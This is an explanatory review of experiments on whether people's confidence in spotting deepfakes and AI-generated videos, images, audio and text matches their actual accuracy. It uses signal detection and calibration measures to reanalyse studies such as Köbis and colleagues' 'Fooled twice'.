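# Are people's confidence judgments about spotting synthetic media calibrated to their accuracy?

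## How accuracy, bias and confidence are measured

Synthetic media are videos, images, recordings and texts that AI has generated or substantially altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a video, image or recording in which AI has replaced or imitated a person's face or voice. Anyone can now make synthetic media with public tools, and people do so for entertainment, fraud, disinformation and nonconsensual pornography. Automatic detectors and labels catch only part of what circulates, so much of the checking is left to the people who see or hear it.

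Psychologists call a person's confidence calibrated when it matches their accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right. Calibration matters because someone who is wrongly sure that a copied voice is real has no reason to check, whereas someone who knows they can't tell may hang up and call back on a number they trust. Experimenters have tested whether people's confidence about synthetic media is calibrated, and their findings depend a good deal on how they asked the question.

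### The usual experiment

In most of these experiments, participants see or hear a series of items, normally half real and half synthetic, and judge whether each one is real or made by AI. Many experimenters also ask participants how sure they are, either after each item or once for the whole test. With an even split, guessing at random gives an accuracy of 50% on average.

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 North American residents on images, audio, silent video and video with sound. They laid the survey out like a news feed, did not tell participants what proportion of the items was fake, and reminded them to browse at their normal speed. Overall accuracy was 51.2%, not much better than chance. It was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound.

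All the synthetic items in that study were made before 2023. The faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators, and some of the other pictures came from DALL-E 2. The clips came from face-swapping programs such as DeepFaceLab and from commercial services such as Synthesia and Respeecher. When the team used fakes that others had already published, they confirmed that the source contained artefacts, the visible or audible flaws left by a generator. This makes unusually polished fakes a less likely explanation for the score.

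Familiarity with the subject did not help either. People who called themselves highly familiar with deepfakes scored 51.9%, and those who called themselves unfamiliar scored 51.1%. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, the version published in Communications of the ACM, notes that participants had no captions, comments or sources to check. The scores therefore measure detection by sight and hearing alone, without the context a careful reader could also use.

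*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) is based on 3,002 people recruited in the USA, Germany and China between June and September 2022. Each participant judged about 30 items of a single type, half of them synthetic. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, the news articles from GPT-3 Davinci, and the speech from the text-to-speech combination of Tacotron 2 and HiFi-GAN. Accuracy on faces was 48.6% in the USA, 45.9% in Germany and 49.9% in China. Accuracy on text ranged from 51.5% to 54.5% across the three countries. Accuracy on speech was near 51% in the USA and China but 59.2% in Germany, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the German voice sounding more robotic.

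Reviewers who pool many experiments report slightly higher accuracy, at least for faces. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% accuracy for still faces, with wide variation between studies. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a review of nine face studies, also reports that untrained people perform near chance on high-quality fakes. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers 30 studies of pictures, text and other media. In 17 of them, the researchers could not conclude that people beat chance, and accuracy in those 17 ranged from 28% to 67%. These averages mix generators of very different quality. They also mix measures, and Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, found that differences in how researchers score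 performance make their results hard to compare.

### Sensitivity and bias

An accuracy of 51% could come from guessing at random or from giving the same answer almost every time. Cooke and colleagues' participants were closer to the second. They classified 64.6% of the real items correctly but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones. This gap came from a bias toward answering "real", which they did about 63% of the time whether the item was real or synthetic.

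Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates the two ingredients. It starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of synthetic items that a person calls synthetic, and the false alarm rate F is the share of real items that the person calls synthetic. The theory assumes that every item produces some inner impression of fakeness, that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves (one for real items, one for synthetic), and that the person says "synthetic" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. Two numbers then describe the person:

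d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(70%) is +0.52. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and a d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell synthetic from real. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off, and a positive value means that the person tends to answer "real".

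Suppose a person looks at 50 real and 50 synthetic pictures, catches 25 of the fakes and wrongly labels 15 of the real ones fake. The hit rate is 50%, the false alarm rate is 30% and accuracy is 60%. Sensitivity (d′) is 0.52 and response bias (c) is +0.26. After being warned that fakes are everywhere, the person looks at another 100 pictures, catches 35 fakes and labels 25 real pictures fake, so the rates rise to 70% and 50%. Accuracy is still 60% and d′ is still 0.52, but c has moved to −0.26. The person catches ten more fakes because they call more pictures fake, not because they are better at telling the two apart. A researcher who reported only the share of fakes caught would call the warning a success. In an ordinary feed, where fewer than half the pictures are fake, the same change in rates would add more false alarms than catches.

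The same arithmetic works on the published percentages:

| Who judged what | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined person, before a warning | 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| Imagined person, after a warning | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, all media | 38.8% | 35.4% | 51.2% | 0.09 | +0.33 |
| Frank and colleagues, faces, USA | 22.3% | 25.8% | 48.6% | −0.11 | +0.71 |
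| Frank and colleagues, faces, China | 38.8% | 38.9% | 49.9% | 0.00 | +0.28 |
| Frank and colleagues, speech, Germany | 41.1% | 23.1% | 59.2% | 0.51 | +0.48 |

(In the real rows the accuracies are the researchers' own, and d′ and c follow from their pooled percentages, which tends to understate d′ slightly. For Frank and colleagues, every rating that was not on the "human" side of the scale counts as "synthetic".)

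In the American and Chinese rows, accuracy on faces is almost the same, but the Americans judged about three quarters of all faces to be real, compared with about six in ten for the Chinese participants. Frank and colleagues noticed that a country that did better on synthetic items often did worse on real ones, and the two differences cancelled out.

The sign of c depends on whether researchers treat synthetic or real items as the signal. Switching between them reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Here, a positive c always means a lean toward "real", even if the original paper used the opposite sign. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on generated videos, uses the same convention.

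### Calibration and insight

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches their share of correct answers. Insight is whether they are more confident when right than when wrong, whatever their average confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014) complain in *How to measure metacognition* that researchers often conflate the two.

Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 pictures and get 60 right. Anna says she is 60% sure every time. Her calibration is perfect, but she has no insight into which answers are wrong, so she knows she needs help but not on which pictures. Ben, an example from Fleming and Lau, says he is 90% sure of every right answer and 80% sure of every wrong one. His average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high. Anyone who learned this pattern could identify his 40 wrong answers, but Ben himself feels too sure to question them.

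A single combined score can hide this. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone states and what happened (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. Anna and Ben have similar scores, 0.24 and 0.26. The score equals the unpredictability of the person's successes, plus calibration error, minus resolution, the forecasters' counterpart of insight. That gives 0.24 + 0 − 0 for Anna and 0.24 + 0.26 − 0.24 for Ben.

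Calibration only makes sense if confidence ratings are probabilities. A rating of 70% is too high if people who give it are right less than 70% of the time, but a 4 on a five-point scale has no specified accuracy rate to compare it with. Frank and colleagues used a single scale from −3 ("definitely non-human") to +3 ("definitely human"), which combines judgment and confidence in one number. American participants gave synthetic speech an average of 1.81 and real speech 1.60, so they were, if anything, slightly more confident that the synthetic voices were human. These ratings can't show whether participants were overconfident.

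Insight can be measured without expressing confidence as a probability. One common measure is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, or type 2 AUROC. The experimenter picks a cut-off on the confidence scale and calculates the shares of correct and wrong answers above it. If 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones are above the cut-off, the person has some insight. Repeating this for every cut-off traces a curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Anna scores 0.5, so her confidence does not help distinguish her correct answers from her wrong ones. Ben scores 1 because he is always more confident in his correct answers than in his wrong ones.

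The other measure, meta-d′, is the sensitivity that a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. It is in the same units as d′, so meta-d′ can be divided by d′. If d′ is 1.0 and meta-d′ is 0.7, the person has lost 30% of the evidence behind their answers by the time they rate their confidence. If meta-d′ is 0, their confidence ratings don't distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones.

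Both measures are hard to interpret when people perform close to chance, as they often do when detecting synthetic media. Someone who is purely guessing gets half the answers right by luck and has no way to tell which ones. So when d′ is near 0, insight must be near 0 too, and a low type 2 AUROC may mean only that the test was hard. Dividing by d′ is meant to correct for difficulty, but the ratio is very unstable when d′ is tiny.

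Short tests make insight even harder to measure. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures of insight, found that many depend strongly on task performance, and concluded that none is perfect. He also deliberately corrupted 2% of the confidence ratings to test how sensitive the measures were. On average, they dropped by about one standard deviation of their normal fluctuation with 400 trials per person, but by only about a third of one with 50 trials. Frank and colleagues gave each person 30 or 32 items, and Xue and colleagues gave 18. Tests of that length can provide some information about a whole group's insight, but very little about any one participant's.

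### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfident" is also an ambiguous word. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the literature into three kinds, which they illustrated with a student taking a quiz of ten questions:

- Overestimation is expecting or reporting a higher score than one achieves. The student thinks that she got five right and got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among other people than one's score warrants. She thinks that she came top, and half the class beat her.
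- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above it. In detection experiments this becomes being surer of single answers than one's record of hits and misses warrants.

Xue and colleagues collected three kinds of confidence judgment from the same people. Before the test, participants predicted how many of 18 videos they would sort correctly and how they would rank among 100 American adults. After each video, they rated their certainty from 0% to 100%. Most experimenters measure only one of these judgments and report it as overconfidence.

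People can overestimate their scores without overplacing themselves. Moore and Healy found that on hard quizzes people overestimate their own scores yet rank themselves below others, and they explain this without appealing to vanity. Someone who expects 75% before a test, scores 50% and has only a vague sense of how it went will sensibly guess something in between, say 63%. She knows even less about how others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 75%, perhaps 70%. She has then overestimated her own score and underplaced herself. A detection test on which people score 51% is about as hard as a two-choice test gets, so some overestimation is expected, but overplacement would be more surprising.

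Moore and Healy point out that when a question has only two options, ratings of single answers can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating one's chance of being right. A single rating for the whole test ("how good are you at this?") is also ambiguous. Fleming and Lau note that if such a rating is far off, the person may be unaware of their own mistakes, or may simply dislike giving low numbers.

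### How the method can produce overconfidence

Some overconfidence comes from the confidence scale. When there are two possible answers, many experimenters start the scale at 50%, because anyone who thinks their answer is less likely than that to be right should have picked the other one. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) point out in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that confidence minus accuracy then cannot be negative if accuracy is at or below 50%. Frank and colleagues' German participants got 45.9% of the faces right, so if they had used such a scale, they would have appeared at least four percentage points overconfident, however unsure they felt.

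Careless ratings add to measured overconfidence on a scale that starts at 50%, because errors at the bottom of the scale can only go up. Juslin and colleagues estimated that this alone would produce about six points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy. A scale from 0% to 100% removes that floor, but people who are guessing may answer 0% to mean "no idea". Because a blind guess between two options is right half the time, treating that answer as a probability makes them look underconfident. The scale's starting point matters for interpreting the best-known experiment on deepfake videos, discussed next.

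Researchers have also repeatedly found that people look more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. Part of the effect is arithmetic. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so anything that lowers accuracy raises overconfidence unless confidence falls just as far. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), Merkle proved that the effect must appear whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, and that this condition holds in almost any realistic experiment. Even a judge whose every rating is exactly the right probability shows the effect, because luck changes the judge's score but not their confidence.

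The choice of items also affects measured bias. Juslin and colleagues gathered 130 results from general-knowledge quizzes. When researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined set, such as all the countries of the world, average confidence was 73% and accuracy 72%. When they had picked the questions some other way, confidence was again 73%, but accuracy was 64%. These questions were trickier than the ones people were used to from everyday life.

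Something similar probably happens with fakes. Frank and colleagues took their faces from a collection whose makers had screened the synthetic pictures by hand for obvious flaws. Participants who base their confidence on all the fakes they have noticed in daily life, including clumsy ones, will look overconfident on such a set. This explains the overconfidence but offers little reassurance, because competent fraudsters also discard visibly flawed pictures.

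The last artefact concerns who is overconfident. The Dunning–Kruger effect, hypothesised by Kruger and Dunning, is that people with low ability overestimate their ability because they also lack the skill to judge themselves (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022, *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*). The usual test splits participants into quarters by score and compares each quarter's self-estimate with its result (*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*).

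That comparison can produce the pattern even when people don't differ in skill or self-knowledge. If a thousand people who all have a true accuracy of 60% and all expect to score 65% take a 20-item test, luck will spread out their scores. The bottom quarter will average about 46% and the top quarter about 74%, so the bottom quarter appears to overestimate itself by 19 points and the top quarter appears to underestimate itself by 9. This happens because the same lucky or unlucky score determines both which quarter a person is in and how wrong their self-estimate looks.

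A 2022 experiment, *Skill and self-knowledge*, avoided this problem by measuring skill on a separate block of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated their own scores more (a correlation of −0.43). But performance scores accounted for nearly all of this pattern, and differences in insight had a negligible or weakly opposite effect. Even a separate block does not remove every distortion, because self-estimates are noisy too. Showing that the people worst at spotting fakes also have the least insight into their own accuracy requires a confidence rating for each item and a second set of items to identify the worst spotters.

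## Deepfake videos of unknown people

*Fooled twice: People cannot detect deepfakes but think they can* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on confidence about deepfakes. Both claims in the subtitle are stronger than the data support. Participants did somewhat better than chance, and they overestimated their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on one confidence question but by only about 4 on another.

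### The experiment

The 210 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and most were British. Each watched 16 clips of about ten seconds, as often as they liked, and said after each one whether it was a deepfake. Köbis and colleagues took the clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 collection of videos in which paid performers talk about various subjects. They sampled from the 3,000 clips that were hardest for automatic detectors, but do not say which program made each fake. They avoided famous faces and political subjects so that nobody could rely on having seen a fake before or want it to be true.

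Every clip had a real and a fake version. Each participant saw only one version of each clip, and eight of the clips they saw were fake. The researchers told everyone in advance that each clip had a 50% chance of being fake, and checked that they had understood.

A control group of 74 people got no further instructions. Another 64 read a text by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron about the harm that deepfakes can do. The remaining 72 could earn three pounds if they had correctly judged one clip drawn at random at the end.

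### Accuracy and the lean toward "real"

Köbis and colleagues found that accuracy was 57.6%, or just over nine clips out of 16. The hit rate was 40.2% and the false alarm rate was 24.9%, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.484 and a response bias (c) of +0.518. Participants answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time even though they knew that half the clips were fake, and 14 of them did so for all 16 clips. The researchers suggest that participants may have carried over a habit from daily life, where nearly every video is real.

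People scored low mostly because they couldn't tell the clips apart. Their bias toward answering "real" had little effect on the score. Someone with the same sensitivity and no bias would have scored 59.6%, only two points more. The bias had more effect on the kind of mistake people made. They judged six in ten fakes to be real, but only one in four real clips to be fake.

Neither treatment had a detectable effect:

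| Group | Clips right (of 16) | d′ | c | Motivation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9.11 | 0.44 | +0.56 | 6.19 |
| Text on the dangers of deepfakes | 9.34 | 0.51 | +0.46 | 6.09 |
| Pay for accuracy | 9.24 | 0.50 | +0.53 | 6.25 |

Köbis and colleagues conclude that people lacked the ability to spot deepfakes rather than the motivation. The motivation ratings fit that conclusion, but they were already so high that the treatments could raise them very little, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The 95% margin of error around the text's effect runs from a loss of about two points of accuracy to a gain of about five. The text described the dangers of deepfakes, not their typical flaws, so the experiment did not test whether teaching people what to look for would help.

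### Two confidence questions, two answers

After each clip, participants moved a slider to show how likely their answer was to be right, from 50 (a coin flip) to 100 (certain). The average rating was 77.7%, 20 points above their accuracy.

After the last clip, participants guessed how many of the 16 they had got right, and earned 50 pence if the guess was within one of the true number. The researchers did not mention this question until then. Someone who knew about it could have flipped a coin for every clip, claimed eight correct answers and had a good chance of earning the money.

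On the paid question, participants again overestimated themselves, and by more than chance would easily produce (t(209) = 2.62, p = .009). Köbis and colleagues do not report the size of the error, but their plot of every participant's error gives an average overestimate of 0.66 clips out of 16, or 4.1 percentage points. On average, participants guessed that they had classified 9.9 clips correctly, when they had classified 9.2 correctly. Of the 210 participants, 106 guessed too high, 82 guessed too low and 22 were exactly right.

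These two answers are inconsistent because an average 77.7% probability of being right implies about 12.4 correct answers out of 16, but the same people guessed 9.9.

The slider probably explains part of the overconfidence. Its midpoint is 75, so someone with no opinion who left it near the middle would look about 17 points overconfident. Because the slider starts at 50, careless ratings also push the average up.

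People may also use different evidence to answer the two questions. They can rate a single clip by how real or odd the face looked, but when estimating their total, they can reason that guessing would give eight correct answers and that many of the clips were hard.

Confidence ratings on the slider also changed little with clip difficulty. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% on the hardest clip to 77.6% on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between 73.7% and 82.5%. Confidence was about right on the three easiest clips and up to 28 points too high on the others, so the hard-easy effect appeared within a single experiment.

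The slider is more useful for measuring insight, because its midpoint and its floor are the same for right and wrong answers. Köbis and colleagues report average confidence separately for each kind of answer. The share of correct answers follows from the hit and false alarm rates:

| Answer given | Share correct | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Authentic" | 56% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
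| "Fake" | 62% | 75.7% | 70.6% |

Participants were as confident in their wrong "authentic" answers as in their correct ones, but slightly more confident in their correct "fake" answers than in their wrong ones. They were also more confident in "authentic" answers than in "fake" answers, although the "authentic" answers were less often correct. As a result, their confidence was about 24 points too high for "authentic" answers and 12 points too high for "fake" answers.

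This makes sense if people call a clip fake when they notice a flaw, since an obvious flaw is better evidence than a subtle one. People who call a clip authentic have usually just not noticed a flaw, which is weak evidence when the fakes are good.

The paid guess is better evidence of overestimation than the slider because it can be compared with a true value and participants had a reason to answer honestly. It supports the claim that people overrated their total slightly on average. It cannot show whether they knew which answers to doubt, and the reminder that half the clips were fake may have pulled guesses toward eight.

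### Were the worst detectors the most overconfident?

Köbis and colleagues also report that overconfidence was greatest among the lowest scorers (r = −0.475), and they link this to the Dunning–Kruger effect. They concede that the pattern is often partly mechanical, because low scorers have more room to overestimate themselves. Here it seems to be almost entirely mechanical.

Overconfidence here is the guessed total minus the actual total, so even guesses pulled out of a hat would correlate negatively with the score. Actual totals had a standard deviation of 1.86 clips, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 3.20 for the guesses. If guesses had nothing to do with scores, the expected correlation would be

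r = −1.86 / √(1.86² + 3.20²) ≈ −0.50

The observed value is −0.475, which implies that guessed and actual totals correlated at only about 0.04. On average, a participant with six right answers and one with twelve would both have guessed about ten. Low scorers overestimated themselves because participants' guesses were almost unrelated to their scores, not because low scorers were especially prone to misjudging their ability.

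It is also doubtful that the low scorers were worse detectors. If all 210 people had had the same 57.6% chance of judging each clip correctly, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 12 points, close to the actual 11.6.

### The same collection, with unpaid volunteers

Somoray and Miller (2023) nearly repeated the experiment in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*. In 2022 they recruited 454 unpaid participants, mostly Australians and largely through Reddit and Facebook. Each participant judged 20 clips from the same 2020 collection, knowing that half were fake. Earlier researchers had classed the fakes as difficult or very difficult to spot. Half the participants first read ten tips on visible flaws, which changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence.

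Participants were right 60.7% of the time, but their average confidence rating on the same 50-to-100 slider was 74%, about 13 points too high. When Somoray and Miller asked the same participants how many of the 20 clips they had got right, the average answer was about ten (51%), which was about ten points too low.

Nobody offered these participants money for accurate estimates, so payment is not needed to lower estimates. This complicates one reading of the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues mention earlier work on AI-written text in which overconfidence disappeared once people could earn money by judging their own ability accurately. With videos, asking people to estimate a total seems to lower their estimates with or without payment.

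Somoray and Miller offer two explanations. People may trust their feeling about each clip but fall back on the odds of guessing when they consider the whole test, or they may favour the middle of a slider. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, since 74% is almost exactly the middle. An estimate of ten out of 20 also deserves some suspicion, because people would give the same answer if they had no idea.

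Two other results differed from those of the first experiment. The volunteers called 51% of the clips real, so they did not lean toward either answer. Somoray and Miller think that people who took part unpaid, to see their score, may have been more motivated and relied less on habit. The result shows that people do not always lean strongly toward "real" when they judge this kind of clip. The volunteers with higher scores were also slightly more confident, with correlations of 0.22 for the slider and 0.18 for the total.

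### Clips of famous people

Later researchers have mostly used clips of people viewers might recognise. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Illusions*, showed 110 people 40 celebrity clips with sound, half of them fake. The clips came from the FakeAVCeleb dataset, whose makers cloned voices with SV2TTS, altered lip movements with Wav2Lip and swapped faces with Faceswap and FSGAN. Each participant judged every clip twice, in a different order the second time, and saw the correct label after each answer.

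Participants were 65.6% accurate overall and called 59% of the clips real. Half of the participants had first read a warning about deepfakes with a list of flaws to look for, which made no significant difference to accuracy. At the end of the test, participants rated their confidence in their answers once, and the average was 77.6%. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that people are overconfident by 12 points, the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

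That figure is less reliable than it looks. Accuracy was 63.3% in the first round and 68.0% in the second, and participants rated their confidence after the second. Their confidence was less than ten points above their second-round accuracy. They had also seen the right answer 80 times and a display of the points they had earned, so anyone who used that display to estimate their score should have come close. Either participants ignored this feedback, or they took the question to mean how sure they felt, which can't be checked against accuracy. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), which tested repeated viewing with feedback, also found that confidence exceeded accuracy, but its participants also rated their confidence only once for each set of clips.

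In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) had 195 participants each judge four clips of public figures, two real and two fake, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each clip. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and most were in their twenties. The clips came from a set of 20 that the researchers collected from YouTube and similar sources. The fakes included face swaps, altered lip movements and faces animated to follow another person's expressions.

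These participants did much better. They recognised 79% of the real clips and 72% of the fakes, giving a d′ of about 1.4 and a slight bias toward answering "real" (c of about +0.1). Besides the image, they could use what they might know about how a politician normally talks or whether a statement was plausible. They reported combining visual, audio and background knowledge in about three quarters or more of their judgments. Average confidence was almost the same for real clips (3.57) and fakes (3.56), although accuracy was lower for fakes.

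Chen and Goh report that calibration was worse for fakes. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence level and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across levels. When they calculated it for each participant and then averaged, it was 0.32 for fakes and 0.24 for real clips. But each participant saw only two clips of each kind, far too few for this measure. A perfectly calibrated person who was 75% sure of both answers would have an error of 0.25 if they got one or both right and 0.75 if they got neither. Their expected error would be 0.28, about as bad as the participants' scores. When Chen and Goh pooled all 390 judgments of each kind, the errors were lower and nearly the same, at 0.14 for fakes and 0.13 for real clips.

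The measure also doesn't show whether people were overconfident or underconfident, because it ignores the direction of the gap. The answer depends on how the average confidence rating, 3.57 out of 5, is converted to a probability. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, average confidence was 64%, well below the overall accuracy of 76%, so participants were underconfident. If 1 means 50%, average confidence was 82% and they were overconfident.

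*What I See is What I Hear* (2026) converted a five-point confidence scale to run from 50% to 100%. Hearing viewers were underconfident when they gave low ratings and about right when they gave high ones. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers were moderately overconfident. So a scale that starts at 50% does not always make viewers look overconfident, at least when they do well above chance.

| Experiment | Clips | Accuracy | Confidence per clip | Confidence for the whole test | Answered "real" |
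|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Unknown performers, 2020 collection | 57.6% | 77.7% | 61.7% (paid guess of total) | 67.4% |
| Somoray and Miller | Unknown performers, same collection | 60.7% | 74% | 51% (unpaid guess of total) | 51% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Celebrities, with sound | 65.6% | not asked | 77.6% (one rating) | 59% |
| Chen and Goh | Public figures, with sound | 76% | 3.57 out of 5 | not asked | 53% |

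Much of the difference comes from the clips themselves. *Is this real?* reports that human accuracy on deepfake videos ranged from 58% to 89% in earlier experiments, and the 57.6% in the best-known one is at the bottom of that range. Even videos of strangers can be much easier to judge. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) found that 200 people were 78.4% accurate on deepfakes and real clips of everyday activities filmed with mobile phones.

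A confidence rating of 78% would have been almost exactly right for those clips, though it was 20 points too high for the 2020 clips. If people's confidence stays in the mid-70s whatever they are watching, as the percentage ratings in the table suggest, then how overconfident they are depends mostly on how hard the clips are. Viewers usually can't tell how hard a clip is.

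## Generated videos and pictures of everyday scenes

Newer programs can generate a whole scene from a written description, such as a melting glacier or a kitchen, so there may be no face to examine. In 2025, two research teams had people judge such scenes and rate their confidence, and in both experiments average confidence was close to average accuracy. This seems to contradict the deepfake experiments, in which confidence ratings for single clips were 13 to 20 points too high. But part of the difference probably comes from the rating scales, and the close averages hide large errors by particular people and on particular pictures.

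### Clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney

Xue and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025. They used OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney to generate clips from prompts for everyday scenes about health, the environment and entertainment, such as someone preparing avocado toast. They matched these with real clips on the same topics from TikTok, YouTube and news sites. They dropped generated clips that looked artificial overall but kept some with small physical errors, and used a pilot test with 100 people to remove clips of unsuitable difficulty. Each participant watched 18 silent, looping clips of about seven seconds each, half of them generated.

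Participants were 62.5% accurate, with a d′ of 0.66. They did not lean toward either answer (c was +0.02), whereas Köbis and colleagues' participants had called two thirds of the deepfake clips real. The three confidence questions gave different results:

| Question | Average answer | Actual average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, before the test | 61.9% | 62.5% | −0.6 |
| Certainty after each clip | 63.7% | 62.5% | +1.2 |
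| Own rank among 100 American adults, before the test | 62.8 | 50.0 | +12.8 |

Chance could easily explain the first two gaps, but not the third.

The expected score is the easiest to interpret, because participants predicted how many of 18 answers they would get right. Their average prediction was almost identical to the 61.7% that Köbis and colleagues' participants guessed after judging the 2020 deepfake clips, but accuracy was five points higher on the everyday scenes. Participants in the newer experiment made their predictions before seeing any clips, so they can't have been responding to the difficulty of the test, and the same predictions would have been too high on a harder set.

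Some generated clips are much harder to recognise. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production judged 36 silent clips of film, history and environment scenes. They were about 60% accurate overall but recognised only 43% of the clips generated from text alone. The team did not ask for confidence ratings.

The certainty ratings are harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues treated them as probabilities of being right, but the scale started at 0%, so a low rating may have meant "no idea". If 0% meant a guess and 100% meant complete certainty, the average rating of 63.7% would correspond to an 82% probability of being right, and participants would have been 19 points overconfident. Köbis and colleagues found almost exactly the same overconfidence with a slider that started at 50%. Participants probably differed in how they read the scale,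 so the true gap is likely between 1 and 19 points.

Participants' insight into their own accuracy does not depend on that choice. The published averages and spreads imply that they were about 65% certain when they were right and 61% certain when they were wrong, so their confidence was only slightly helpful for telling which answers to doubt.

### Luck and the lowest scorers

Xue and colleagues also split participants into four groups by score. The lowest-scoring group had expected to get 59% of the clips right but got 45%, while the highest-scoring group had expected 64% and got 82%. The researchers call this consistent with the Dunning–Kruger effect.

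With only 18 clips, however, luck moves people between groups. If everyone had the same 62.5% chance of judging each clip correctly, their scores would still differ, with a variance of

0.625 × 0.375 / 18 ≈ 0.013

The observed variance in scores was 0.137² ≈ 0.019, so luck may account for about 70% of it. This estimate is rough because it treats all clips as equally hard. In the pilot test, accuracy on individual clips had a standard deviation of 16 points. Even if all of that variation reflected real differences in difficulty, luck's share would still be about 62%.

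If 30% of the spread reflects skill, the best estimate of a group's true accuracy is only 30% as far from the average as its score. For the lowest group that is 62.5 + 0.3 × (45 − 62.5), or about 57%. The same calculation for every group gives:

| Correct answers (of 18) | Score | Estimated true accuracy | Expected score | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 45% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 10–11 | 59% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
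| 12–13 | 69% | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| 14–18 | 82% | 68% | 64% | 67% |

The lowest group's overestimation shrinks from 14 points to about 2, and the highest group's underestimation shrinks from 18 points to about 4. "The worst are the most overconfident" is therefore a poor summary of these data, although a weak form of the pattern remains. Estimated true accuracy rises by 11 points from the lowest group to the highest, while expected scores rise by only about half as much.

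People's expectations seem to have had little to do with their performance. Expected scores had a standard deviation of 19 points, against roughly 8 for true accuracy, and the published spreads imply a correlation of about 0.13 between expected and actual scores. People stated their expectations before the test, so luck during it can't have produced the spread in expectations. Many participants were overconfident and many were underconfident, and their errors cancelled out in the average. Xue and colleagues cite a similar mix from a 2026 study of manipulated videos by Fatima, Wu and Uzun, in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% underconfident.

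Short tests also make it hard to estimate how many people can detect generated video. Runway, a company that sells a video generator, showed 1,043 people 20 five-second clips each, half of them from its Gen-4.5 model, and reported that over 90% could not reliably tell the difference. Passing required 15 correct answers out of 20. Someone who is right 70% of the time would fail that test in 58% of attempts, so many of those who failed may have had some ability.

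### Why participants ranked themselves too high

Moore and Healy's account of overconfidence predicts that people will rank themselves too low on a hard test, but Xue and colleagues found that participants ranked themselves too high. The timing may explain the difference, because the account concerns people who have already found the test hard, and these participants ranked themselves before seeing any clips.

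The comparison group may also explain part of the 12.8-point gap. Participants estimated their rank among 100 American adults, but the researchers calculated their actual rank among the other participants, which averages 50 however skilled the group is. The participants were volunteers from an online research platform, and more than half had a university degree. If they are better than the average American at spotting generated video, part of the gap reflects real skill.

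### Certainty, "human-made" answers and sharing

Participants with more overprecision (certainty beyond what their accuracy justified) were slightly more likely to call clips human-made. The link was statistically significant, but participants one standard deviation higher on overprecision (about 20 points) had a c only 0.04 higher, equivalent to calling about 1.5% more of the clips human-made.

The link with sharing was stronger. After each clip, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends, and the average was 2.4. Participants whose overprecision was one standard deviation higher gave ratings 0.33 points higher on average, even after Xue and colleagues controlled for overestimation, overplacement, demographics and use of AI tools. When they analysed all three kinds of overconfidence together, overestimation and overplacement were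 no longer significantly linked with sharing.

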